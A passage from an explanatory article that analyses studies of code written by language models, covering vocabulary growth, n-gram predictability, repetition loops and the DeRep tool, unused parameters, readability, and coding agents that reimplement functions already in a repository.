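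The 2025 version of the study gives the average number of tokens per function, so we can replace "half" with an estimate for each model. Each total in the table is the average from Cotroneo and colleagues multiplied by the number of functions. The last column gives the value of β at which human code of the same length would have a vocabulary the same size as the model's.

| | Distinct tokens | Total tokens (millions) | Distinct per 1,000 | Break-even β |
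|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, human | 70,542 | 40.6 | 1.7 | |
| Python, gpt-3.5-turbo | 62,717 | 22.6 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder | 60,199 | 19.5 | 3.1 | 0.22 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder | 63,265 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| Java, human | 57,356 | 26.5 | 2.2 | |
| Java, gpt-3.5-turbo | 52,540 | 17.0 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder | 47,737 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Java, Qwen2.5-Coder | 50,698 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 0.19 |

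The figure for Qwen's Python is the least certain. Its functions average 4.47 lines in the 2025 version and 7.23 in the 2026 version, yet the number of distinct tokens is the same in both. If the total number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of lines, the break-even exponent would be about 0.27.

Heaps' law exponents are usually well above all of these values. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), which applies the law to ingredients, gives a typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 for words. The exponent for code may well be higher. The largest of Hindle and colleagues' ten Java projects has 28 times as many tokens as the smallest and 12 times as many distinct tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.75. The same calculation for their C code, which they grouped by type of application, gives about 0.9. These figures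 are rough because each compares two different bodies of code instead of following one as it grew. But with any exponent in this range, the models' vocabularies look large for the amount of code they wrote.

### Why the reverse conclusion is also unsafe

The tokens in this count can be pieces of names rather than whole names, so the count does not show that the models use a more varied vocabulary than people. Cotroneo and colleagues used OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4, which breaks uncommon words into pieces from a fixed list of about 100,000. It might split `registeredStudent` into `registered` and `Student`, for example, and neither would count as new if other functions already contained them. The 2026 study reports identical counts for Python and Java, so its counts for those languages rely on the same method.

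A comparison with whole-token counts shows how much this matters. Hindle and colleagues found 98,652 distinct tokens among the 6.8 million in a single Java project, Eclipse. The human Java code in the rewriting study comes from 4,296 repositories and is about four times as large, but it has only 57,356 distinct tokens.

When the list of possible tokens is finite, vocabulary growth must eventually stop. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) models this case and finds that the exponent falls towards zero as the text gets longer. The human Python code already contains about 70% of the tokens on the list, and many of the rest belong to languages that seldom appear in code. The code's exponent at this size could therefore be far below 0.4, and either above or below the break-even values.

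If a random half of the human functions were deleted, a piece that occurs in only one function would have an even chance of disappearing, while a piece that occurs in hundreds would almost certainly remain. To lose 12% of the vocabulary, about 24% of the pieces would have to occur in just one function, or somewhat fewer if others occur in only two or three. Neither version of the study reports how many pieces are that rare.

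Researchers with the data could settle the matter by randomly drawing human functions until they had as many tokens as a given model wrote, then counting the distinct tokens. They could also count whole names and plot vocabulary size as the sample grows. *Neurograf v1* (2026) recommends growth exponents for this kind of comparison and uses them on Romanian text sources of very different sizes. Researchers would have to measure the exponents over the same range of lengths, because the exponents can change as a text grows, as *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) explains.

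### Vocabulary growth at different temperatures

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did look at growth in an earlier study, *Between Lines of Code*. They took 10,000 human-written Python functions from CodeSearchNet, which also supplied the Python and Java functions for the rewriting study, and gave each function's signature and comments to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama. They ran the model at two *temperatures*. A model almost always chooses the most likely tokens at a low temperature and chooses less likely ones more often at a higher temperature.

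Vocabulary grew more slowly in CodeLlama's code than in human code at a temperature of 0.2. Shi and colleagues do not report the same difference at 1.0. Both human code and CodeLlama's roughly followed *Zipf's law*, by which a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common token occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. But CodeLlama used tokens ranked between 10 and 100 more often than people did, especially at the lower temperature.

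This is better evidence of a narrow vocabulary than a total count is, because it compares the two vocabularies as the amount of text increases. However, it covers only one small model, and the result depends on temperature, which users can change. Improta and colleagues used the settings that each model's developers recommend, so temperature may also explain some of the differences between their models.

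The most common tokens in the human code and CodeLlama's code were mostly the same punctuation and keywords. But `raise` and `TypeError`, which Python programmers use to report errors, were more prominent in CodeLlama's code. This counts against the theory that models write short functions because they leave out error handling, although the model may only be adding the same routine check everywhere. Identifiers made up a smaller share of CodeLlama's code, which also used slightly more literal values.

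Shi and colleagues also found that CodeLlama's code was more predictable than human code, based on the probabilities a language model assigned to each token. The difference was largest for spaces and line breaks. If the scoring model was CodeLlama itself, the result is partly circular, because a model tends to generate tokens it assigns high probabilities.

### Predictability with and without names

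Improta and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate n-gram predictor on each author's code. They removed comments, put each function on one line, and split the text into tokens (words and symbols), this time keeping each name whole and discarding all spacing. For each author, they trained on 90% of the code and tested on the remaining 10%, repeating this until they had tested every part. They tried sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and found little improvement beyond 6.

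On this test, the models were not consistently more predictable than people:

- In Python, human code needed 5.06 bits per token, gpt-3.5-turbo's 5.26 and DeepSeek-Coder's 4.31.
- In Java, all three models needed fewer bits than the human 4.33, with DeepSeek-Coder lowest at 3.43.
- In C, human code needed 4.61, Qwen2.5-Coder's 4.59 and DeepSeek-Coder's 3.69.

To separate naming from structure, they then replaced every identifier and literal value with a label for its role, so that a line such as `total = price * 2` became something like `VARIABLE = VARIABLE * NUMBER`. They left keywords, operators and brackets unchanged.

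With names masked, human code was the least predictable in all three languages. In Python, it required about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for gpt-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. In C, the figures were about 0.85 for human code and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-Coder. These figures are for sequences of ten tokens, and at that length the masked code was still becoming slightly easier to predict as sequences grew longer.

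Python code from gpt-3.5-turbo was 0.20 bits harder to predict than human code with names included but 0.13 bits easier without them, so its names must have been unusually hard to guess. Its function names averaged 17.6 characters, against 13.7 for human ones. Long, descriptive names may help a reader, but they are less predictable than `x` or `data`. The model probably also had to invent many of its names, since it often seems to have worked without the original signature.

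The masked difference is small in absolute terms, with a perplexity of about 1.9 for human Python against 1.7 or 1.8 for the models. Most masked tokens are easy to guess in both. Part of the difference may also come from function length. Every Python function begins with a stock pattern (`def`, a name, brackets, a colon), which takes up a larger share of a short function. Suppose the pattern has 10 tokens of 0.3 bits each and every other token carries 1 bit. A 140-token function then averages 0.95 bits per token and a 70-token function 0.90, even though the rest of the code is equally predictable. Judging by these invented numbers, length could explain a noticeable part of the gap, but not all of it.

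The predictor trained on human code had roughly twice as much code to learn from, which should have made human code look more predictable. Human code was still less predictable, so the masked result is considerably better evidence of a structural difference than the vocabulary count.

Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) stress in *CODEBERT-NT* that naturalness is relative to the training code, and that n-gram results are sensitive to the tokenizer and smoothing method, so values from different setups are not directly comparable. The 4.33 bits for pooled human Java therefore does not conflict with the figures below 2 bits that Hindle and colleagues found for some single projects.

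### Predicting one author from another

A predictor trained on one author's code can also score another's. The resulting *cross-perplexity* is low when the second author writes things that were common in the first author's code. Improta and colleagues calculated it for every pair of authors, using six-token sequences and leaving names in the code.

Predictors trained on a model's code did badly on human code. Their perplexity was almost 90 in Python, 45 to 55 in Java, and 96 to 143 in C, compared with about 33, 20 and 24 for predictors trained on human code and tested on held-out human code. The penalty was much smaller when predictors trained on human code were tested on the models' code, which they predicted fairly well.

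Similarity is only part of what cross-perplexity measures, because some code is easy for any predictor. The one trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's Python had a perplexity of 31 on DeepSeek-Coder's code and 38 on gpt-3.5-turbo's own. To compensate, Improta and colleagues defined the distance between two authors from the extra bits needed. Rearranged slightly, their formula is:

d(A, B) = ½ × [(H(A→B) − H(B→B)) + (H(B→A) − H(A→A))]

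H(A→B) is the cross-entropy of a predictor trained on A's code and tested on B's. Each difference is therefore the cross-entropy added by using a predictor trained on the wrong author's code. For a predictor trained on model-written Python and tested on human Python, the difference is about 1.4 bits per token.

They then grouped the three models and the human code by repeatedly joining the closest ones. In all three languages, the models joined each other before any joined the human code. In Python and Java, gpt-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder were the closest pair. In C, the OpenAI model (gpt-oss-20B) was closest to the human code and DeepSeek-Coder was furthest from it.

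Some of this distance must come from missing context. Human functions use helpers and settings from their own projects, and a model given only a description had no access to those names. The predictor trained on human code could have learned many of them, because there were about 23 functions per repository in Python, 52 in Java and 16 in C. Improta and colleagues do not say whether they kept each repository's functions together when splitting the code into training and test sets. If they split at random, the predictor would usually have been trained on other functions from the project it was being tested on, which would lower the human baseline and increase the measured distance.

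### Thousands of people against one model

The human side of these comparisons pools code from everyone who contributed to 12,632 Python, 4,296 Java and 17,139 C repositories. Pooling can make programmers look unpredictable even if each of them is perfectly regular. Suppose half of all programmers always write `i += 1` and the rest always write `i = i + 1`. A predictor trained on one person's code can predict what follows `i` with certainty, while one trained on everybody's code must give each form a probability of one half, which adds one bit of entropy each time.

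The 2016 reprint of Hindle and colleagues' *On the Naturalness of Software* gives a sense of how large this effect could be. It reports 3 to 4.5 bits per token when a predictor scored C programs of the type it had trained on, such as mail or graphics software, and typically 5 to 5.5 on other types. The usual difference of about one bit is larger than DeepSeek-Coder's advantage of 0.75 to 0.92 bits over human code with names included. The effect of pooling should be smaller than that, since a pooled predictor has trained on every type of program. The models' functions also covered the same topics as the human ones, because they came from the same descriptions, so pooling adds variety in style and project-specific names but not in subject matter.

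Masking removes the names, and the tokenizer had already removed differences in layout, so the remaining variety is in structure, such as whether a function returns early or nests its conditions. One-bit disagreements like the one over `i += 1` would have to occur about once every eight tokens to produce the 0.13-bit gap between human code and gpt-3.5-turbo's. That seems too often for pooling to explain the whole gap, but these results don't rule it out.

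Pooling could also explain the asymmetric cross-perplexities. If a model's code follows one common human style, the training data for a predictor trained on all human code will include many examples of that style, while a predictor trained on the model's code will have few examples of other styles. Code by a single programmer with firm habits might then differ from the pooled human code as much as the models' code does. Improta and colleagues could check this by adding several large individual projects to their grouping. They could also pool code from many models, treat it as the work of one author, and see whether its masked cross-entropy rises to the human level.

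Pooling many people's code is appropriate for studying how the world's code changes when one model does work that thousands of people used to do. For these models, the pooled comparison shows that the code's structure becomes more uniform. A team can't use it to determine whether a model's function is more formulaic than one written by a particular colleague.

None of these tests covers a recent model. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 but measured neither vocabulary nor cross-entropy. One indirect sign of a change is that the defects in Opus's code had a mix of types similar to those in human code, without the excess of class-design warnings that DeepSeek-Coder's repeated scaffolding had produced. Opus's functions were also nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so comparing vocabularies in those languages would need little correction for length.

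## Repeated and unneeded code within one answer

The predictability results describe habits that recur across thousands of functions. A model can also repeat itself inside a single answer, and some older models kept going until they reached the limit on output length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Code Copycat Conundrum*, give this example of generated code:

```python
if k == 2:
    return maxarr - minarr
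if k == 3:
    return maxarr - minarr
```

The obvious next line is `if k == 4:`, and Python's grammar sets no limit on how many such blocks can follow.

### How a model gets stuck

A language model writes one token at a time and bases each token's probability on everything before it, including its own output. Each copy of a pattern therefore makes another copy more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in English text in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin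 with.

The simplest way to choose tokens is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable one. Once another copy of the pattern is the most probable continuation, a greedy model writes it, which makes the next copy even more probable, and the loop continues until the model reaches its output limit. A model that instead samples tokens at random according to their probabilities can leave the loop. If each copy has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a sampled answer contains nine more copies on average. At 99%, the average is 99 more, so sampling does not help much once the pattern is firmly established.

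Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, found the same effect in code. In their example, CodeLlama wrote an endless chain of `elif` branches with different conditions and contents, and the probability of another `elif` rose as the chain grew. They call this *structural repetition* and found it more common than exact copying. To detect it, they translate the code into grammar rules, so that all the branches look alike.

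They then tested CodeLlama-7B on prompts that had led models into repetition, and on correct programs to which they had added repeated code. It never finished an answer under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.8, it finished 52% to 77% of its answers, depending on the set of prompts. These figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often models enter one. Dong and colleagues' remedy lowers the score of tokens that would continue the pattern, multiplying it by 0.9 for each repetition found. Ten repetitions reduce the score to about 35% of its original value. With this change, the model finished 91% of its answers to the benchmark prompts.

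### Measuring repetition

Liu and colleagues tested 19 open models for repetition in the code they generate. The models were released between January 2023 and April 2024 and have 1.1 to 34 billion parameters. Each used greedy decoding, with a limit of 512 tokens, on the Python and Java versions of HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems. Liu and colleagues sorted the repetition into 20 patterns at three levels. Some patterns occur within a line, such as the repeated digit in `min_count = 9999999999`. Others repeat whole statements, such as one test after another, or whole blocks, such as a function defined several times. Repetition of blocks was the most common kind in most of the models.

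They used three measures, each running from 0 to 100:

- rep-3 = 100 × (1 − distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)
- rep-line = 100 × (1 − distinct lines / all lines)
- sim-line = 100 × (1 − groups of similar lines / all lines)

Here, two lines are similar if their similarity score, based on how many words must change to turn one into the other, is above 0.8. A word is a name, keyword or number, and blank lines don't count.

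The fragment at the start of this section has 12 words, which form ten three-word sequences. Nine are distinct, so rep-3 is 10. Three of the four lines are distinct, so rep-line is 25. The lines `if k == 2:` and `if k == 3:` share two of their three words, too few to count as similar, so sim-line is also 25. If the pattern continued through 100 values of `k`, rep-3 and rep-line would both be just over 49.

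The table combines HumanEval and MBPP in Python. The Java benchmark has no human solutions to compare with.

| | rep-3 | rep-line | sim-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference solutions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of the 19 models | 27.3 | 17.8 | 39.2 |
| WizardCoder 15B (lowest) | 4.4 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B (highest) | 47.2 | 35.7 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, instruction-tuned | 35.5 | 23.6 | 46.3 |

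Measured by rep-3, the average answer from CodeLlama 13B was nearly as repetitive as 100 copies of the `if k` block. WizardCoder's answers were close to the human solutions in repetition and had fewer similar lines, so even in 2023 not all models were this repetitive.

### Deleting the repeats

Liu and colleagues built a tool called DeRep, which works on a finished answer. It looks for repetition in three steps and stops as soon as it finds some:

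1. It searches for repeats within a line, starting from the last line, which is especially suspicious if it is longer than about 150 characters.
2. It compares each line with the one before and finds the longest run of similar lines.
3. It compares neighbouring blocks of lines, trying every block length from two lines to two thirds of the answer.

DeRep then keeps the first copy and deletes the rest, including any partial copy at the end, so A, B, B, B, C becomes A, B, C. This can delete code that the program needs. For example, one of the 20 patterns is a run of assignments such as `int i = 0;`, `int j = 0;` and `int k = 0;`, but a program that uses `j` fails without the second line.

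On six versions of DeepSeek-Coder, DeRep cut rep-3 by 91.3%, rep-line by 93.5% and sim-line by 79.9%. *Pass@1*, the percentage of tasks a model solves with a single answer, rose by 208.3% over plain greedy decoding.

The average of the three repetition measures fell from 30.7 to 3.6, below the human solutions' average of about 5. Less repetition is not always better, however. A general-purpose repetition penalty, which makes every token already used less likely, lowered the average further, to 1.7. But programs have to reuse their variable names, and Pass@1 was only 14.9% with the penalty. For one version of the model, Pass@1 fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

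### A very low starting point

The 208.3% gain was a rise in Pass@1 from 10.8% to 33.3%, so two thirds of the answers still failed. The instruction-tuned 33-billion-parameter model rose from 15.3% to 38.5%, although its developers had reported about 79% on similar Python benchmarks, according to Improta and colleagues. Because the starting scores were so low, much of the gain probably came from repairing answers that the test set-up had spoiled.

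Liu and colleagues found 10,399 repetitive answers in a preliminary analysis, and 89.9% of them had reached the token limit. Many of the repeated blocks were extra functions and tests, which would normally come after the requested function. A model that doesn't stop when the function is complete keeps generating until it reaches the limit. If the limit cuts it off in the middle of a statement, the whole file may fail to run even though the requested function is correct, and deleting the surplus can fix this. Generating up to the limit would also explain why repetition was lower on tasks with longer reference solutions, which leave less space to fill.

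Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally reduces repetition, but in five of the seven direct comparisons in their results, rep-3 was higher for the tuned version. The prompt format may have contributed to these higher scores, because the models were given only a signature and description, while instruction-tuned models usually take requests in a particular chat layout.

*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that the amount of repetition depends heavily on the test set-up. It used the HumanEval tasks and small versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, also with a temperature of 0, but followed the prompt format recommended in each model's documentation. Two researchers examined the 492 answers by hand, starting from comments by GPT-4o mini. They found duplicated code in 4.9% of CodeLlama's answers and 1.8% of DeepSeek-Coder's. By contrast,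 CodeLlama 7B had a rep-line of 34.2 on the same tasks in Liu and colleagues' test, and its tuned version had 20.3. Rep-line measures a share of lines rather than a share of answers, but people reading the code would be unlikely to miss repetition on that scale.

DeRep also had much less effect in ordinary use. In a one-week trial on code completions at a partner company, rep-3 fell by 7.0%, rep-line by 8.6% and sim-line by 3.3%. The scores were fairly high before the tool ran, with a rep-line of 24.7 in Go and 24.6 in C++, compared with 12.8 in Python. Much of this repetition may be harmless, because a line containing only a closing brace counts as repeated when it recurs, and Go and C++ programs have many such lines.

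Newer models rarely seem to get stuck repeating themselves on short tasks. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen 3.5 on LeetCode problems, with temperature 0 (in effect, greedy decoding) and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Each model passed the tests on 94.5% to 95.6% of the problems. An answer that loops until the limit will almost always fail, so at most about one in twenty answers can have done so. However, the problems date from before 2022 and may have been in the models' training data, and loops could still occur in much longer outputs.

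### Unused parameters

An answer can also contain unneeded code without repeating anything. Improta and colleagues looked for it with *static analysis*, which checks code for suspect patterns without running it. For example, it warns about parameters that a function never uses. In the table, the share of unused parameters is the number of these warnings divided by an estimate of the total number of parameters. The estimate is rough because some answers were empty or contained several functions.

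| | Unused parameters | Mean parameters per function | Share unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, human | 27,000 | 2.32 | 4% |
| Python, gpt-3.5-turbo | 33,000 | 1.66 | 7% |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder | 112,000 | 2.08 | 19% |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder | 213,000 | 2.16 | 35% |
| C, human | 17,000 | 2.17 | 3% |
| C, gpt-oss-20B | 23,000 | 2.14 | 4% |
| C, DeepSeek-Coder | 88,000 | 1.75 | 18% |
| C, Qwen2.5-Coder | 53,000 | 2.10 | 9% |

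Improta and colleagues suggest that the models copy parameters from the prompt without using them in the function. But DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen had to follow signatures that already contained those parameters, so any answer that did less than the original had to leave some of them unused. In the earlier `load_settings(path, strict=False)` example, the three-line version ignores `strict` because it leaves out the check that `strict` switches on. The problem is the missing check, and deleting the parameter would only break any code that passes it.

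The fixed signature can't fully explain the unused parameters, because gpt-oss-20B received the exact signature in C and left hardly more parameters unused than people did. Of the three models, it wrote the longest C functions, while DeepSeek-Coder, which had the highest share unused, wrote the shortest. We would expect this order if parameters went unused because the models left out behaviour the functions needed. Omitted behaviour may also explain Qwen's 35% in Python. Its code triggered about 31,000 warnings for an unnecessary `pass`, a statement that does nothing and is often used as a placeholder, so some of its functions may have been little more than stubs.

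Unused local variables are a fairer test than unused parameters, since the prompts don't require them. The checker found about 13,000 in the human Python code and 14,000 in gpt-3.5-turbo's. The model wrote only a little over half as many tokens, so its rate per token was nearly twice as high. DeepSeek-Coder had no more than about 13,000, in slightly less code than gpt-3.5-turbo. The models therefore probably wrote more unneeded code per token than people did, but the difference is far smaller than the counts of unused parameters suggest.

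### Class scaffolding and debug output

DeepSeek-Coder often wrapped Python functions in small classes, which led to 64,279 warnings about classes with too few public methods, or about 23 for every 100 answers. Its Java code triggered about 42,000 warnings for fields that could have been constant and 16,000 for unused private fields.

The human code could hardly trigger such warnings, because the dataset's creators had already taken the functions out of their classes. Some of the signatures may also have led the models to add a class, because a Python method normally has `self`, the object it belongs to, as its first parameter and looks incomplete on its own. A developer who wanted one function still has to remove the scaffolding, but these counts don't show whether people would have written less of it in the same position.

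Leftover debug output is easier to compare. In Java, the checker flagged `System.out.println`, which prints straight to the screen, about 38,000 times in DeepSeek-Coder's code, 13,000 times in Qwen's and 10,000 times in gpt-3.5-turbo's. This warning was not among the five most common for human code, the fifth of which appeared about 10,000 times. A separate security checker found 17,533 cases of active debugging code in DeepSeek-Coder's code and 1,948 in human code. Real projects usually have their own logging systems, which the models could not see, so printing was sometimes the easiest choice. Printing also changes what the program does, so it isn't strictly unneeded code, though few maintainers would want to keep it.

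Claude Opus 4.8's code for its 600 tasks triggered 933 defect warnings of all kinds, compared with 947 for the human functions. The comparison does not count unused parameters separately.

### Unnecessary steps and comments

The hand-checked study of 492 answers looked for unneeded steps as well as duplication. The most common kind was an unnecessary `else`:

```python
if stock == 0:
    return "sold out"
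else:
    return "available"
```

The function has already returned if `stock` is 0, so the last line doesn't need the `else`. The researchers found this in 17.5% of answers. They found needlessly repeated steps, such as computing the same value twice, in 5.3%, and steps that contributed nothing to the result in 2.4%. The logic was wrong or partly wrong in about two thirds of the answers, so redundancy was a minor problem by comparison for these small models.

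*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* includes no human code for comparison, but Improta and colleagues ran a checker on both human and model code that flags nearly the same pattern as its unnecessary `else`. The checker found an `else` after a `return` about 8 times per 100 human Python functions, compared with 9 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 12 each for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. The human functions were about twice as long, so the gap per line is wider. In a survey of 58 researchers and practitioners who mostly use language models for coding, respondents rated the importance of the unnecessary `else` at 2.59 out of 5, compared with 3.02 for duplicated code.

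Ye and colleagues studied what makes the newer models' code hard to read. They took 1,000 Python functions from open-source projects and 1,735 popular LeetCode solutions, all from before 2022, and had the five models write code for the same tasks. The models' code and the human code scored about equally on an automatic measure of readability. The models' code scored higher in 57% of comparisons on the project functions and 51% on LeetCode.

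To find out how the problems differed, they picked the most readable of the five models' answers to each task, paired it with the human version, and sampled 1,000 pairs. Two annotators then labelled the problems in the less readable half of each pair. These are some of the counts:

| Problem | Human code | Model code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing explanation | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
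| Excess complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |
| Duplicated code | 6 | 2 |

The human version was less readable in 733 pairs and the model's in 267. If the annotators labelled all of these, about 6% of the less readable human versions and 18% of the less readable model versions were excessively complex, and 0.4% and 9% had redundant comments. Duplication would then have affected just under 1% of each. However, there are few labels for 1,000 pairs, so the annotators may have labelled only some of them. Redundant comments are more common in the models' code either way, but the difference in complexity depends on how many of each were labelled.

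The human code lacks explanation partly because of the study's method. For the functions from real projects, Ye and colleagues used the docstring to write the prompt and kept only the body as the human version. A programmer who had explained the code in the docstring could therefore appear not to have explained it.

This invented example has two of the problems they describe in the models' code:

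```python
# Multiply the price by the quantity
total_price = price * quantity
result = total_price
return result
```

The comment repeats the line below it, and `result` is another name for a value that already had one. Line counts that exclude comments miss the redundant comment. Cyclomatic complexity misses both problems because neither the comment nor the extra variable adds a branch.

Part of this verbosity depends on the prompt. When Ye and colleagues added instructions about style, or about what to avoid, to a minimal request, Claude 4.6's readability score improved significantly. But the prompt features they tested explained, in total, less than 30% of the variation in readability.

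## Rewriting code that the repository already contains

A function can be free of repetition and unneeded lines and still be redundant, because the project already has another function that does the same job. Suppose a project contains this helper for splitting a list of email addresses:

```python
def split_addresses(text, sep):
    return text.split(sep)
```

A coding agent working in a different file needs the same thing and writes:

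```python
def get_emails(line, mark):
    found, start = [], 0
    for i, ch in enumerate(line):
        if ch == mark:
            found.append(line[start:i])
            start = i + 1
    found.append(line[start:])
    return found
```

The two functions return the same result for any single-character separator, so they are type 4 clones. Such clones are hard to detect automatically, which makes it difficult to measure how often agents write them.

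### Why text matching misses rewritten functions

Most clone detectors compare either sequences of tokens or syntax trees. A tree-based tool compares the grammatical structure of the code, so an extra pair of brackets makes no difference. Neither kind of detector would match the two functions above, because one is a single call and the other is a loop with a condition.

Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010), in *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, tested how well clone detectors find independently written code that does the same thing. They asked computer science students to write a Java function that splits a string of email addresses and separates the valid ones from the invalid. They received 109 versions that passed all the tests, so a perfect detector would match every version with every other. The token-based tool ConQAT matched only 0.1% of the pairs over nearly their whole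 length. The tree-based tool DECKARD, which could process 50 of the versions, matched 0.8%. Counting pairs that shared any matching fragment raised the figures to only 3.2% and 9.7%, with settings so loose that they would cause too many false alarms in ordinary use. They also compared 55 pairs by hand and found that all but four differed in their algorithm or data structures. They thought no existing method of comparing program text could overcome such differences.

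Clone detectors that learn from examples score well on standard benchmarks, but their scores depend partly on how the code is written. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied 51 kinds of small rewrite that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a`. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that the detector reports. The F1 score started above 90% in 25 combinations of detector and dataset, and after all the rewrites it fell by at least 10 points in 21 of them.

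People rewrite existing code too. Juergens and colleagues read part of JabRef, an open-source reference manager. One class had 52 general-purpose methods for tasks such as handling strings and files, and 32 of them behaved at least partly like other code in JabRef or in Apache Commons, a widely used library. Eleven were equivalent to Apache's versions. Bauer, Völke and Jürgens (2014) give some reasons in *A Novel Approach to Detect Unintentional Re-implementations*. Developers on a large project can't keep track of everything it contains, and finding, understanding and adapting an existing function may take more effort than writing a new one.

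### Comparing behaviour, meaning or calls

Researchers can find code that does the same thing but is written differently by running it. Jiang and Su fed random inputs to fragments of the Linux kernel and grouped those that gave the same outputs. According to Juergens and colleagues, about 58% of the similar code in these groups had different syntax. But Bauer and colleagues report that a similar experiment on Java worked poorly because most of the fragments produced no output or failed with an error, and the method counted all of these as equivalent.

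Another approach uses an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a trained model produces from a piece of code. The model should give related functions lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is *cosine similarity*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Because the model has learned from a lot of code, it may produce similar lists for a loop that splits a string and a call to `split`.

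Two functions can be very similar without being interchangeable, such as one that saves a customer's record and one that deletes it. Bauer and colleagues manually checked 250 matches from their own detector, which compares the names that files declare. They classed 195 as potential reimplementations, but only 11 of those provided the same functionality. Another 98 covered different aspects of the same concept.

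Researchers can also compare *call graphs*, which record which functions call which. Suppose `monthly_report` calls five helper functions. If new code calls four of those helpers but not `monthly_report` itself, it probably reimplements `monthly_report`. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts new code as reimplementing an existing function if it calls at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls, excluding Python's built-ins, but does not call the existing function itself. The rule is applied only to functions that call at least three others.

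This rule would miss the email example, since neither version calls helpers, and would miss a copy whose author also rewrote the helpers. It can also raise false alarms, because the matching calls may be spread over several new functions that together do something different.

### Pull requests by agents and people

Huang and colleagues used embeddings to score the 617 pull requests from crewAI. Their model came from a family that Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues introduced in *CodeSage* to measure how closely pieces of code are related in meaning. They call the result for each pull request its Max Redundancy Score:

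MRS = max over new functions f of [ max over existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

Here v(f) is the embedding of f. If a pull request adds `parse_date` and `send_invoice`, and their closest matches in the repository have similarities of 0.82 and 0.35, the pull request's score is the maximum, 0.82. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because a single duplicate of an important function can cause maintenance problems.

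The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The two distributions were similar at low scores, but agents had more pull requests between 0.3 and 0.8.

Ordinary measures of size and branching hardly differed between agents and people across the full set of 3,858 pull requests. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines of code and people 23.0, though people removed more, at 25.5 lines against 16.6. Among more than 22,000 changed files, only 11 changes fell into the high-complexity category, 5 by agents and 6 by people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which used pull requests from the same collection, AIDev, also found relatively small differences in added and changed lines. A team that tracked only size and branching would therefore not notice if its agents were reusing less code.

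### Other explanations for the gap

Both averages are surprisingly low. A pull request that adds any function is scored on the closest match in the whole repository, and functions in the same project usually have something in common. An average of 0.15 suggests that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. The formula gives no value for such pull requests, and Huang and colleagues do not say whether they counted these as zero or excluded them.

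If pull requests without new functions were counted as zero, the averages depend heavily on how often each group adds functions. Suppose every pull request with a new function scores 0.6, whether an agent or a human wrote it. The reported averages would then result if 48% of the agents' pull requests and 26% of the human ones added a function, even with no difference in reuse.

The complexity results offer a rough check. In the full set, 85% of the changed files had a complexity score of zero. Even a function with no branches scores 1, so most of these changes probably added no functions. The share of zeros was nearly the same for agents (84.7%) and people (85.5%), so zeros are unlikely to explain the whole gap unless crewAI is unusual in this respect. The check is rough because it counts files, and one pull request can change many.

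Taking the maximum also tends to give larger pull requests higher scores, since one with ten new functions has ten chances of a high score. Test functions within a project tend to look alike, and Huang and colleagues do not mention excluding them, so agents could score higher just by writing more tests.

The most direct check would be to read the high-scoring pairs and decide whether the existing function could have done the job. Huang and colleagues manually checked ten results, but only to see whether they had correctly filtered out moved and renamed functions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calibrated a similarity score using pairs of training texts and benchmark problems. The chance that a pair were duplicates rose with cosine similarity, and a practical cut-off lay between 0.5 and 0.6. That cut-off can't simply be applied to other embeddings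 and kinds of text, but with one calibrated for crewAI, researchers could report the share of pull requests that probably contain a duplicate, which is easier to interpret than an average similarity.

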